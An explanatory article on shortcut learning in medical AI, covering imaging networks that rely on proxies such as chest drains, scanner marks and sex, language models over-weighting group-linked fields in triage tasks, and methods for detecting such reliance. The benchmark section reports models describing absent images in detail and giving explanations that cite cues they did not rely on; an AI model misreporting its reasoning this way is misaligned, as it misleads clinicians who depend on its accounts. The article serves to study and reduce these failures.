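X-rays carry letters marking left and right, and text that varies between hospitals. The effect of these marks on a model is hard to separate from that of the X-ray machine. In a Spanish collection that Pedersen and colleagues used, images from one manufacturer's machines had an "R" in the corner. When their network appeared to respond to the manufacturer, they could not tell whether it was detecting the machine's image noise or the letter.

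A hospital's images can still differ from others after a visible mark is cropped out or covered. The photoacoustic network could still recognise the machine from small patches of tissue, well away from the areas with the most obvious faults.

### The patient's age, sex and race

Neural networks can detect a patient's sex, approximate age, obesity and pacemaker from a chest X-ray. Jabbour and colleagues tested this on 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital and on two large public collections. For sex, which doctors find hard to tell from these images, the AUROC was 0.96 in the Michigan patients and 1.00 in both public collections. The researchers suspected that the network used breast tissue, but maps of the areas it responded to also highlighted the shoulder blades. The AUROC was 0.97 for pacemakers and 0.91 for obesity. For whether a patient was above or below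 about 60, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.95.

The result for race was much weaker. The network distinguished Black patients from others with an AUROC of 0.66 (uncertainty range 0.54 to 0.79). Age alone would have given 0.61, so the network may have relied partly on age. But only 9% of the patients were Black, so the study is little evidence of how well a network could do with more data. The network may also have relied on age to predict insurance status. In one of the public collections, it did so with an AUROC of 0.70, the same as age alone gave.

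Jabbour and colleagues also studied what happens when such an attribute correlates with a diagnosis. In the most extreme version, every training patient with heart failure had the attribute and nobody else did, but the two were uncorrelated among the test patients. When the attribute was sex, the AUROC for heart failure was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a network trained on a similar amount of data without the correlation. For pneumonia, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.53 in one public collection and from 0.82 to 0.63 in the other. Performance also fell when the attribute was race, even though a network trained to predict race could barely do so. It did not fall for pacemakers, which are easy to see, but few patients had one and the estimate was very uncertain.

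This suggests one way a network could diagnose some racial groups less accurately than others. If heart failure is more common among the Black patients in its training data, perhaps only because of which clinics supplied the images, the network may estimate a higher probability of heart failure for everyone it classifies as Black and a lower one for everyone else. Black patients would then get more false alarms, and other patients would have more missed diagnoses. Bender and colleagues saw this pattern of errors when comparing machines.

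However, a network can be less accurate for one racial group without using race. It may have had fewer images of that group to learn from, or the recorded diagnoses may be less accurate for that group, as they were for patients who had more trouble getting care. To link the gap in accuracy to the use of race as a proxy, researchers would need to change how strongly race correlates with the diagnosis and see whether the gap changes too. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) took up the equivalent question for sex in photoacoustic imaging. In the 2026 data, the machine affected the images more than the patient's sex did.

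### Other signs of disease

A proxy can also be a real medical finding other than the one the developers wanted the model to detect. Doctors examine tumour tissue under a microscope and grade it by how abnormal the cells look. Some networks are trained to predict a tumour's biomarkers, such as a genetic fault, from the same images. ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* reports that such networks reached an accuracy of just over 80%, compared with about 75% from the grade alone. Their accuracy fell substantially within a single group, such as high-grade breast cancers. A network that relied mainly on grade would lose accuracy there, because all the tumours have the same grade.

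The pathologist already knows the grade, so the hospital would learn nothing new from most of that 80%. The network might still help with a rough first sorting of cases, but a doctor who treated its output as a genetic test result could choose the wrong drug for a patient whose tumour is unusual for its grade.

Chest X-ray models seem to mix up findings in a similar way. *RoentMod* describes a program that edits an X-ray to add a chosen disease. Its developers added one disease to each of a set of X-rays with no findings, then gave the original and edited versions to existing models. The models' estimates rose for other diseases too. Part of that rise may be reasonable, because some lung diseases look alike or commonly occur together, and part may come from the editing program adding more than the developers intended. But a model that reports pneumonia whenever an X-ray shows fluid in the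 lungs has not learned to distinguish the two.

### Beer and refried beans

A network's success at predicting something from an image does not show that the body holds a sign of it. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans, and the networks succeeded to some extent. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate and notes that the predictions came with maps of the "important" parts of the image. Someone who saw such a map without knowing the question might well have believed that it showed a medical finding.

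The researchers attribute the predictions to confounders such as X-ray equipment and the markers that clinics put on their images, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. One plausible causal graph is

diet ← region → clinic → appearance of the X-ray.

People in different regions eat different things and go to different clinics, so an image that reveals the clinic also gives some information about diet. Features of the patient's body may also help with the prediction. If women in the study were less likely to drink beer, for example, a network that could recognise sex from the bones would predict beer drinking a little better than chance.

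Attempts to remove the confounders helped only slightly. Hill told Dartmouth Health that when the researchers stopped a network from learning one, it learned another it had previously ignored. The networks could even learn the year a clinic took the X-ray.

The correlation was real in these data, but it would be a mistake to infer that diet leaves a mark on the knee. Such an inference is easy to reject for refried beans, but much harder when a network predicts something plausible, such as a future heart attack, from images taken with the same equipment at the same clinics.

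### Subgroup gaps, edited images and new hospitals

A gap between subgroups is the easiest of these results to obtain, because researchers only need to label the test images and compare scores. But one subgroup may be harder to diagnose than the other. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a network that found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, and the difficulty of seeing subtle fractures is enough to explain that gap without a proxy. A large pneumothorax is easier to see than a small one and more likely to get a drain, so cases with drains could be easier even for a network that ignored the drain. They could also be harder, because a working drain leaves less air to see. Comparing pneumothoraces of similar size would help to separate reliance on the drain from differences in difficulty.

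Small subgroups also make differences in performance harder to interpret. In the Spanish collection, Pedersen and colleagues found a pneumothorax AUROC of 0.852 for one manufacturer's images and 0.801 for the other's, but the first figure is based on only four patients with the disease.

Editing an image avoids differences between patients, because the same person appears in both versions. If removing the drain from an X-ray lowers the estimated risk of pneumothorax, the drain or some trace of the edit must have caused the change. But editing can only test a proxy that someone has thought of and is able to edit. Nobody could draw the combination of faint patterns that distinguishes one photoacoustic machine from another, for example.

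Testing a model at a new hospital doesn't require guessing which proxy it uses, and it measures how well the model works there, which is what a prospective user most wants to know. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* cites a pneumothorax model whose AUROC was 0.87 on the collection it was trained on and 0.74 on another. The patients, machines and labels all change between collections, so the cause of such a drop is unclear. Testing across these two collections also would not have exposed a reliance on drains, because the 2022 networks did better on X-rays with drains in both.

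The experiments by Jabbour, Won and Bender and their colleagues identify causes better, because they compare networks that differ mainly in how strongly the proxy correlates with the diagnosis during training. But they create that correlation deliberately, and often make it perfect, so they show what networks can do, not how often hospital products do it. Kina and Petersen used a milder setting, in which 75% of the training X-rays with pneumothorax had a drain. One of their networks did far worse than guessing when only the drain or only the disease was present, which is some of the best evidence that networks use drains. Hard cases can lower a score towards 0.5, the level of guessing, but a score far below 0.5 means that the network systematically ranked patients with a drain and no pneumothorax above patients with an untreated pneumothorax.

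## Do large language models rely on proxies too?

Developers train an imaging network on labelled images to make one diagnosis. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a vast amount of text and then takes on whatever task a user describes in the *prompt*, the text it receives. It can therefore acquire a proxy during training or from the prompt. For example, it might learn from hospital notes in its training data that staff treat frequent visitors as less urgent, or it might pick up a pattern from past cases that a user includes in the prompt. Researchers have found that models rely on both kinds of proxy, but it is harder to say how much they should.

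### A test with a known right answer

A patient's neighbourhood or insurer may be informative about their health, so a model that uses these details is not necessarily making a mistake. Judging whether it is requires knowing how informative they are. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, simulated the patients so that this would be known.

Each prompt described two patients by a list of numbers and asked which to treat first. In the main version, each patient had twelve numbers. Eight always contributed to the patient's true risk, and the other four were proxies. Every patient also belonged to one of two groups, which the prompt never mentioned, and the proxies tended to be higher in one group. Wu and Xiao controlled how much the proxies added to the true risk, and could set that amount to zero.

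To measure reliance, the researchers took one patient in each pair and changed only the proxies, first to the values that patient would have had in one group and then to the values for the other group. If a model picks the patient 60% of the time with one set of values and 39% of the time with the other, its reliance is the difference, 21 percentage points. They showed each of the 99 pairs in both orders to cancel out any preference for whichever patient came first.

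They compared the result with two references. One is the true rule, which always picks the patient at higher risk. The other is a Bayesian linear regression, which treats large weights as unlikely until the data support them. It learned from the same eighty past patients, with risk scores, that the language model saw in its prompt. The true rule gives the right reliance for someone who knows everything, and the regression shows how much reliance eighty examples can justify. The results were, in percentage points:

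| | Worthless proxies | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0 | 6 | 17 | 27 |
| Regression | 0 | 4 | 13 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 21 | 26 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 22 | 25 | 21 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

When the proxies were uninformative, the regression's choices did not move on average, while the language models' choices moved by 21 to 29 points. As the proxies became more informative, the regression relied on them more, but the language models' reliance hardly changed. Wu and Xiao summarised this adjustment as a slope, where 1 means that a model adjusted as much as the regression and 0 means that it did not adjust. Pooled over Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, the slope was 0.05. Two further runs of GPT-5.6 Terra gave 0.28, but with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.53.

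The models' error rates help to explain this. When the proxies were worthless, the models ranked 30% to 38% of the pairs wrongly, compared with 2% for the regression and 50% for guessing. Adding the eighty examples to the prompt changed each model's error rate by less than six points. The models had therefore learned very little from the examples about any of the fields, so it is not surprising that they failed to learn which four to ignore. In a smaller version of the task, where the prompt stated the weights, Claude ignored the proxies completely.

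The comparison favors the regression a little, because it assumed, correctly, that risk was a weighted sum of the fields. Claude and Qwen also had to choose without reasoning step by step first, but GPT-5.6 Terra did reason, and its reliance was the highest of the four. The names of the proxies may also have misled the models. Wu and Xiao call the names neutral, but they include "inflammation composite" and "oxidative stress ratio", which a doctor might also take as signs of illness. Names can't be the whole explanation, though, because with eighty examples the models also relied, by 17 to 26 points, on worthless proxies with names like "occupation exposure score" or "community health index".

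### Numbers that look like a scale

Another possible explanation is that the models treated higher numbers as a sign of greater need. They would then rely on the proxies to roughly the same extent however informative the proxies were. They would also favour the hidden group with higher proxy values, even without detecting that the groups existed.

Wu and Xiao tested this by changing only how the proxies looked. They divided each proxy into four bands and labelled the bands either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both versions contained the same information, and the proxies were useless in both.

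| Model | Ordered levels | Arbitrary codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

All four models relied more on the ordered levels, although DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance. Qwen still relied on the codes by 10 points, so order accounts for only part of its reliance. Outside the simulation, the concern would be ordered fields that differ between groups, such as income bands, credit tiers and area deprivation scores.

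To test unordered fields, Wu and Xiao gave Claude a task built from real records of diabetes patients discharged from American hospitals between 1999 and 2008. Claude had to decide which of two patients should get a follow-up call first. The correct answer depended on nine clinical fields, and the proxies were who paid for the patient's care and how the patient came to be admitted. The researchers replaced these two entries with ones typical of Black or white patients, but the prompt never gave the patient's race. Over 1,200 pairs, this moved Claude's choices by only 0.2 points on average, with an uncertainty range of −0.5 to 0.9.

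That fits the idea that unordered categories give a model less to misread, but it is weak evidence about the payer field, which the replacement rarely changed. In a second experiment, Wu and Xiao always changed the payer, from the private insurer Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. They also made Medicaid a real sign of risk, so that the change would shift the true rule's choices by 10.4 points. It shifted Claude's choices by 40.3 points, about four times as much, so Claude did use an unordered field but gave it too much weight.

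### Learned in training or picked up from the prompt

Wu and Xiao's experiments with names reveal associations that the models learned in training. When the prompt contained no examples, giving the proxies social names instead of medical ones lowered reliance on them by 20.7 points for Claude, 15.2 for GPT, 9.1 for Qwen and 6.6 for DeepSeek. The numbers given to the models were identical, so the models must have been responding to what they had learned about the words. They may have understood that a higher "community health index" suggests less need, or training may have made them cautious about details linked to social groups, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

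Examples in the prompt can also make a language model rely on proxies. In one experiment, Wu and Xiao chose the eighty patients so that each proxy had a correlation of 0.4 with the risk score but added little once the other fields were known. Compared with examples that had no such correlation, these raised Claude's reliance on the proxies by 12 points, but raised that of the regression, which takes the other fields into account, by only 2. Claude made the same mistake as a model that relies on deafness to predict bladder cancer when the patient's age is in the record.

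However, Claude did not consistently follow the correlations in its prompt. In the main experiment, the average correlation between proxies and risk scores rose from 0.12 to 0.49 as the proxies became more informative, but Claude's reliance on them hardly changed. When the examples had no correlation, Claude still relied on the socially named proxies by 15.7 points, although it had ignored them without examples. Merely seeing the past cases seems to have weakened whatever effect the names had.

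### Why a changed answer is not enough

Researchers often test a model for bias by changing one detail about a person and checking whether the answer changes. Such a test can miss whether the model's reliance on that detail is excessive. DeepSeek's reliance on the proxies was 24 points when they were worthless and 21 when they were most informative, so the test would have given almost the same result both times. Yet nearly all of the reliance was excessive in the first case, while in the second it was close to what the regression supported.

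A model can also rely on a field too little. When the proxies were informative but had social names, and the prompt contained no examples, replacing them moved Claude's choices by −0.5 points, compared with 10.1 for the true rule. A test that looked only for changed answers would have passed Claude for ignoring useful evidence. Accuracy doesn't measure reliance either. With two different sets of examples, Claude ranked 27.3% and 25.8% of pairs wrongly, but its reliance was 10.1 points with one set and −8.1 with the other.

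MedGuard, a set of 1,000 medical safety questions, uses the simpler kind of test. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) explains that the fairness questions change only a patient's sex, race or ethnicity, and that a model counts as equitable if its prediction stays the same. The average score for race across 16 models was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5. Half of the fairness questions ask for a prediction of death and half for a prediction of healthcare costs. But an accurate forecast of costs might well differ by race, given the spending gap that Obermeyer and colleagues found. Whether anyone should use such a forecast to allocate care is a separate question. The low score is worrying because it shows that the models' answers were sensitive to race, but it doesn't show how many of the changes were errors.

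### Stigma in emergency records

A study of emergency departments comes closer to measuring harm, because it compares the models' choices with what later happened to real patients. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), Philip Jarrett's team tested three open-source language models on records from two American academic hospitals. The team paired patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival, where only one later deteriorated, and asked the models which patient to prioritise. Given only neutral clinical information, all three models picked the right patient much more often than chance.

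*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the researchers then added a detail to the summary of the patient who would deteriorate, trying 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor made a model switch its choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor description caused some harmful shift with every model and both hospitals' records. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. This fits the MedGuard result, because a model can change many answers in both directions without consistently disadvantaging anyone.

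The team suggests that the models absorbed the stigma from clinical language, which would make this a proxy learned in training. That is plausible, because staff are known to take "frequent flyers" less seriously. But the percentages don't show how much of the effect was unjustified. If frequent visitors really do deteriorate less often than other patients with the same symptoms, even a perfect model would give them somewhat lower priority and would sometimes be wrong about an individual. The test would count all of those cases as harm, because the team added the detail only for patients who did deteriorate. Separating prejudice from information would require knowing how well frequent visits predict deterioration at these hospitals.

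The team also compared neutral and stigmatising wording, and the stigmatising version did more harm in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Some of that difference may come from the facts rather than the tone. For example, one pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which describe patients in different medical situations.

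### Medical exams without the picture

Companies often support claims about a model's medical ability with its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Many of these questions combine an image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash, with a short case history and several possible answers. If a model can answer correctly without the image, a high score is poor evidence that it can read images.

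In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from questions published by two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the New England Journal of Medicine questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. Answering correctly without the image is not necessarily a fault, because a case history is legitimate evidence and a good doctor could often work out the answer from it.

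Some models beat chance without the image even on 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without it. There were usually five options, so guessing would give 20%, but GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored 37.7% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.1%. The clue seems to have been in the set of options. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, GPT-5 fell to 20%, even though the right answer was still there. With the image, the same change raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected if it was using the image to rule out implausible options. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image, mainly because it often declined to answer, which is the best response when the image is missing.

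Gu and colleagues also swapped the image in 40 questions for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. This is still far above chance, so GPT-5 was using the images for many of these questions, though not reliably. Part of the drop may have occurred because the new images were harder to read.

Newer models had similar problems. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Mirage* on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Guessing accounts for part of that, since a model that scores 60% on four-option questions would keep 42% of its score by choosing at random. But guessing doesn't explain why the models often described the missing image in detail. They also did worse when told that there was no image and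 asked to guess, so benchmark designers who screen questions this way may miss some that a model can answer without the image.

The same researchers showed how such a proxy can arise in training. They took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the benchmark, it outperformed every leading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It can only have learned patterns in how the questions were written. The new questions shared those patterns, so they could not expose the problem, just as a held-out test from the same hospital could not.

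Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, identified some of the patterns by editing questions. In six medical benchmarks, the right answer was the longest option 35% of the time, compared with 22% expected by chance. Lengthening one or two wrong options, while keeping them wrong, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.6 percentage points across 17 model versions. In many of the questions they newly got wrong, the models chose a lengthened option. The length cue is in the prompt, but the models must have learned to associate length with correctness during training, because the prompt contains no past questions to learn it from.

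They also removed arrows and circles that people had drawn on images. Some models' explanations had often mentioned these marks, but those models lost little accuracy without them. A model's explanation is therefore not a dependable guide to what the model relies on.

Better-designed questions reduce the problem. *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark of brain scans, balanced the answers and removed wording that hinted at them. Accuracy without the scans was still 49.4%, ten points above chance and close to the 48.9% that clinicians averaged on a sample of the questions. Wang and colleagues selected and repaired 1,000 questions on which models averaged only 5.2% from the text alone. That is well below chance, which suggests that the selection favoured questions the models happened to get wrong. With the images, the average was only 26.6%.

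### Do stronger models do better?

Some large language models rely on some proxies. Lengthening the wrong options lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance, and lowered the accuracy of its smaller versions, mini and nano, by 2.8 and 6.3 points. GPT-5.4 also lost the least of the three when Wang and colleagues removed two other kinds of hint from the options. Size helped less consistently in other model families. With the lengthened options, the largest Qwen3.5 model lost 5.6 points and the smallest lost 7.2. But the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, lost 9.3 points, more than the 8.0 lost by the 4-billion-parameter version.

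Accuracy without images is a poor way to compare models' reliance on proxies, because a more capable model can also infer more from a case history. On the New England Journal questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell 13 points without the images and GPT-4o's fell 30. The smaller drop could mean that GPT-5 reasons better from the text, uses more hints in the answer options, or refuses to answer less often.

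In Wu and Xiao's task, GPT-5.6 Terra's advantage over three other models depended on how much it had to work out. With six fields and worthless proxies, it ranked 8.6% of pairs wrongly and had a reliance of 6.6 points, while the others had error rates of 21% to 33% and a reliance of 16 to 20 points. With twelve fields, its error rate rose to 33% and its reliance was the highest of the four. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol might handle twelve fields as well as GPT-5.6 Terra handled six, but Wu and Xiao did not test those two.

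## How can reliance on a proxy be detected and reduced?

Tests for shortcut learning exist, but Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for it nor report it. They reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analysed 37 of them in detail. The computation required may partly explain why most studies do not run the tests. The least demanding test needs only the training data, but one of the most convincing requires training more than a hundred extra networks, and no test is conclusive on its own.

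### Auditing the data before training

A proxy can mislead a model only if it predicts the label and the model can detect it in the input. Developers can check both conditions before training. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for this called G-AUDIT, which extends the approach of *Data AUDIT* (2023) from images to text and tables. The work has since appeared in the journal npj Digital Medicine, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

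The audit gives two scores to every attribute that somebody recorded alongside the data, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph. *Utility* is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

H(Y) is the label's entropy, a measure in bits of how uncertain it is, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the attribute. In the invented archive of 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of which show a pneumothorax, the label's entropy is 0.47 bits. Knowing whether there is a drain lowers it to 0.26 bits. The drain's utility is therefore 0.21 bits, or 46% of the total. (G-AUDIT also adjusts for the number of categories an attribute has.)

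*Detectability* measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the input. The auditors train a network to predict the attribute, then calculate the mutual information between its predictions and the true values on data it has not seen. They train separate networks on patients with and without the disease, so that an attribute doesn't seem detectable only because it is correlated with the disease, which is visible in the image.

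Drenkow and colleagues audited a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled as malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

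The height and width of a photograph can reveal which camera or clinic it came from, even though they have nothing to do with cancer. The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions, so the networks must have inferred the original size from other traces. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes how such a correlation can arise. One dataset combined images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic, which used different cameras. The cancer clinic also often put a ruler in the picture to track a tumour's growth. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three riskiest attributes in the table.

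To find out how much a utility as small as 0.05 could harm a model's performance, the researchers added to the images an artificial mark that any network could detect. They gave the mark a similar utility in the training data and reversed its relation to the label in the test data. The AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly a worst case, because real attributes are harder to detect and their correlations seldom reverse completely.

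A doctor has to judge each attribute that the audit flags, because a high score does not mean that the attribute is a flaw in the data. In 34,386 intensive-care records, the most detectable attributes included both missing measurements and the use of a ventilator. Patients on ventilators are usually very ill, so it may be reasonable for a model that predicts deaths to use that information.

The audit also covers only what somebody has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would have found the chest-drain problem automatically, but the labels that came with those X-rays did not mention drains, so somebody would first have had to suspect the drains and label them.

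### Comparing groups of patients

Once a model is trained, the simplest test is to group the test cases by diagnosis and by the suspected proxy, then count the errors in each group. Error rates can differ widely between groups even when the overall score is good. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites chest X-ray studies in which the share of ill patients that a model detected differed between racial groups by more than 28 percentage points in some cohorts.

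Checking both false alarms and missed cases helps to distinguish reliance on a proxy from a difference in difficulty. A network that relies on drains will miss untreated pneumothoraces, and it will also report a pneumothorax in patients who have a drain but whose lung has recovered. A difference in difficulty would not explain those false alarms. The Jerusalem Post mentions a skin-lesion model that produced 40% more false positives when clinicians had marked the skin. This is not conclusive, because doctors mark the lesions that worry them, and the harmless ones they mark may look more like cancer than most harmless lesions do.

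### Hiding or editing part of the image

Developers can test whether a model relies on one region of an image by hiding that region or hiding everything else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) did both in *Mask of truth*, using 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained a network on full images to recognise five conditions, including pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The network's AUROC for effusion was 0.86 with the lungs blacked out, but only 0.47, no better than guessing, when just the lungs were visible.

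The 0.86 is weaker evidence of a proxy than it seems, because the fluid collects around the lungs. A mask that follows their outline may leave some of it visible, and the outline itself shows the shape of the lungs. Sourget and colleagues therefore also removed a whole rectangle around the lungs. Networks trained and tested on what remained still had an AUROC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia, which is much harder to explain without a proxy. A radiology resident who looked at some of the images with the key region removed found only two of the 35 cases of the five conditions they contained. One was an enlarged heart that the mask had not covered.

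The score of 0.47 is also ambiguous because the network had never seen lungs on a black background, and networks often fail on unfamiliar kinds of image regardless of what they normally rely on. When the researchers left the whole rectangle around the lungs visible, the score was 0.91.

Removing part of an image can create a proxy. Developers of networks that diagnose Alzheimer's disease routinely remove the skull from brain scans before training. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* reports that this improved a network's results but led it to rely on features that the processing had introduced, such as measures of brain volume.

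Developers can also edit only the suspected feature out of an image. Sourget and colleagues describe recent programs that do this with image generators. One lets the user mark both the area to change and the area to keep, which should make it less likely that removing a drain also alters the lung.

### Testing at a new site

Sourget and colleagues also tested their networks on 22,004 X-rays from the American NIH collection. The network trained on full images had an AUROC of 0.72 for effusion and between 0.56 and 0.72 for the other four conditions, well below its scores on the Spanish images. Networks trained on images without lungs mostly scored close to 0.5, as would be expected if the cues outside the lungs were specific to the Spanish collection.

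But networks trained on the lungs alone did little better, at 0.53 to 0.60. The American test images were all unmasked, so a network trained on masked images was being tested on an unfamiliar kind of image as well as on new patients. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the drop comes from proxies, but the scores do show that none of these networks was ready for use in an American hospital.

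### What a network encodes and what it uses

Researchers can also freeze a network and train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict an attribute such as sex from the numbers in one of the network's last layers. If the probe succeeds, the network encodes the attribute.

A network can encode an attribute without using it. Suppose the last layer receives two numbers for each X-ray, one that tracks fluid in the chest and one that tracks the patient's sex, and calculates its score as 3 × fluid + 0 × sex. A probe would recover the patient's sex perfectly, although sex has no effect on the score.

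Something similar happens in real networks. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, trained one network on chest X-rays in which 99.5% of the women had an effusion and 99.5% of the men did not, and another on data where sex and effusion were unrelated. A probe recovered sex about equally well from both, with an AUROC of 0.92 for the biased network and 0.91 for the balanced one, but the biased network had a much lower worst-group accuracy.

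Probes can miss information too. *SHORTKIT-ML* compared 13 automatic methods that search a network's internal representation for sensitive attributes. In chest X-ray models, probes easily detected sex but not race, although several other methods flagged race. Race may be encoded in a form that a simple probe can't detect, and Achara and colleagues note that other researchers have predicted race from several kinds of medical image.

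Three of the 13 methods also gave false alarms, reporting a shortcut every time in artificial data that contained none. The false alarms disappeared when at least seven of the 12 methods tested on those data had to agree. For real chest X-rays, the paper excluded the three unreliable methods, and only two to five of the other ten indicated that the models encoded sex.

### Shortcut testing

Researchers can test whether a network uses an attribute by changing how strongly the network encodes it and seeing whether the network's errors change too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, did this for age. They trained a chest X-ray network to predict the patient's age as well as the diagnosis, with the two tasks sharing every layer except the last. Training the network to predict age well makes the shared layers encode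 age more strongly, and reversing the training signal from the age task makes them encode it less.

The researchers trained five networks, each with a different random seed, at each of 25 strengths of this signal, for a total of 125. They used a probe to measure how well each network encoded age, and also measured how steeply its rates of correct detection and false alarms changed with age. If the networks that encode age more strongly also have more unequal error rates across ages, age is probably influencing the diagnoses.

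To check the method, the researchers widened or closed the age gap between people with and without an effusion by removing some patients from the training data. They also tested a network that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding of age went with more unequal errors.

| Diagnosis and training data | Age gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
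| Effusion, original data | 3 years | 0.22 |
| Effusion, biased data | 11 years | 0.67 |
| Effusion, balanced data | About 0 | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Acne | 19 years | 0.18 (not significant) |

How well a network encoded age was, on its own, a poor indicator of whether it relied on age. Some networks trained on balanced data encoded age as well as some trained on biased data, with probes missing patients' ages by about nine years on average in both groups. But error rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the balanced group and 47% in the biased group.

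The acne network encoded age strongly and was considerably less likely to recognise acne in older patients, but Brown and colleagues found no significant link between the two. They suggest other possible causes, such as a condition looking different in some groups or being labelled less accurately there. However, the acne correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 they count as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data, so the result is only weak evidence that the network did not rely on age.

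The same test gave a clearer result for race. In a network that detects enlarged hearts, stronger encoding of race was associated with more unequal errors (correlation 0.47).

Shortcut testing can detect a shortcut, but it doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does or how much reliance would be justified. Wu and Xiao could measure justified reliance for language models only because they had simulated the patients. Shortcut testing can also give misleading results if the extra networks barely differ in how strongly they encode the attribute, or if some groups of patients are too small for a reliable error rate.

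### Attribution maps

An attribution map colours each part of an image according to how much it contributed to the network's output. One way to estimate this is to cover the parts in various combinations and record how the output changes. Such a map can expose an obvious proxy. Sourget and colleagues' maps showed that a network was using pacemakers, as well as the heart, as evidence of an enlarged heart. With the lungs removed from the images, though, the maps highlighted areas near the edge for no apparent reason. A map of regions also can't reveal a cue that covers the whole image, such as a scanner's noise.

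Even a map that highlights the right place can be misleading. Doctors look for glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They compare the disc with the hollow at its centre, because the size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. Sourget and colleagues' maps highlighted the disc. But when they trained a network on the disc alone, then slightly enlarged the visible area in images of only one diagnosis, the AUROC reached 1.0. That network was responding to size, and the network behind the maps may have been doing the same.

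Achara and colleagues try to make maps more reliable by comparing them across many images and three networks. Their method, OSCAR, uses:

- the network under test;
- a reference network for the same diagnosis, trained on data where sex and disease are unrelated;
- a network that predicts sex.

For every test image, OSCAR divides each network's map into regions and ranks them by importance. It then takes each region's median rank across the images. The score is a partial correlation, which measures how closely the tested network's ranking matches the sex network's after controlling for the reference network's ranking. For the biased chest X-ray networks, the score was 0.90 to 0.92 with one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 with another. It fell towards zero as the researchers added more men with an effusion and women without one, even though the probe results hardly changed.

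OSCAR requires images that line up with one another, and the quality of its results is limited by the quality of the maps it uses. It also needs the balanced reference network, and a team that can train a good one could often use that network instead. Achara and colleagues suggest using OSCAR to decide whether an imbalance is harmful enough to justify discarding data.

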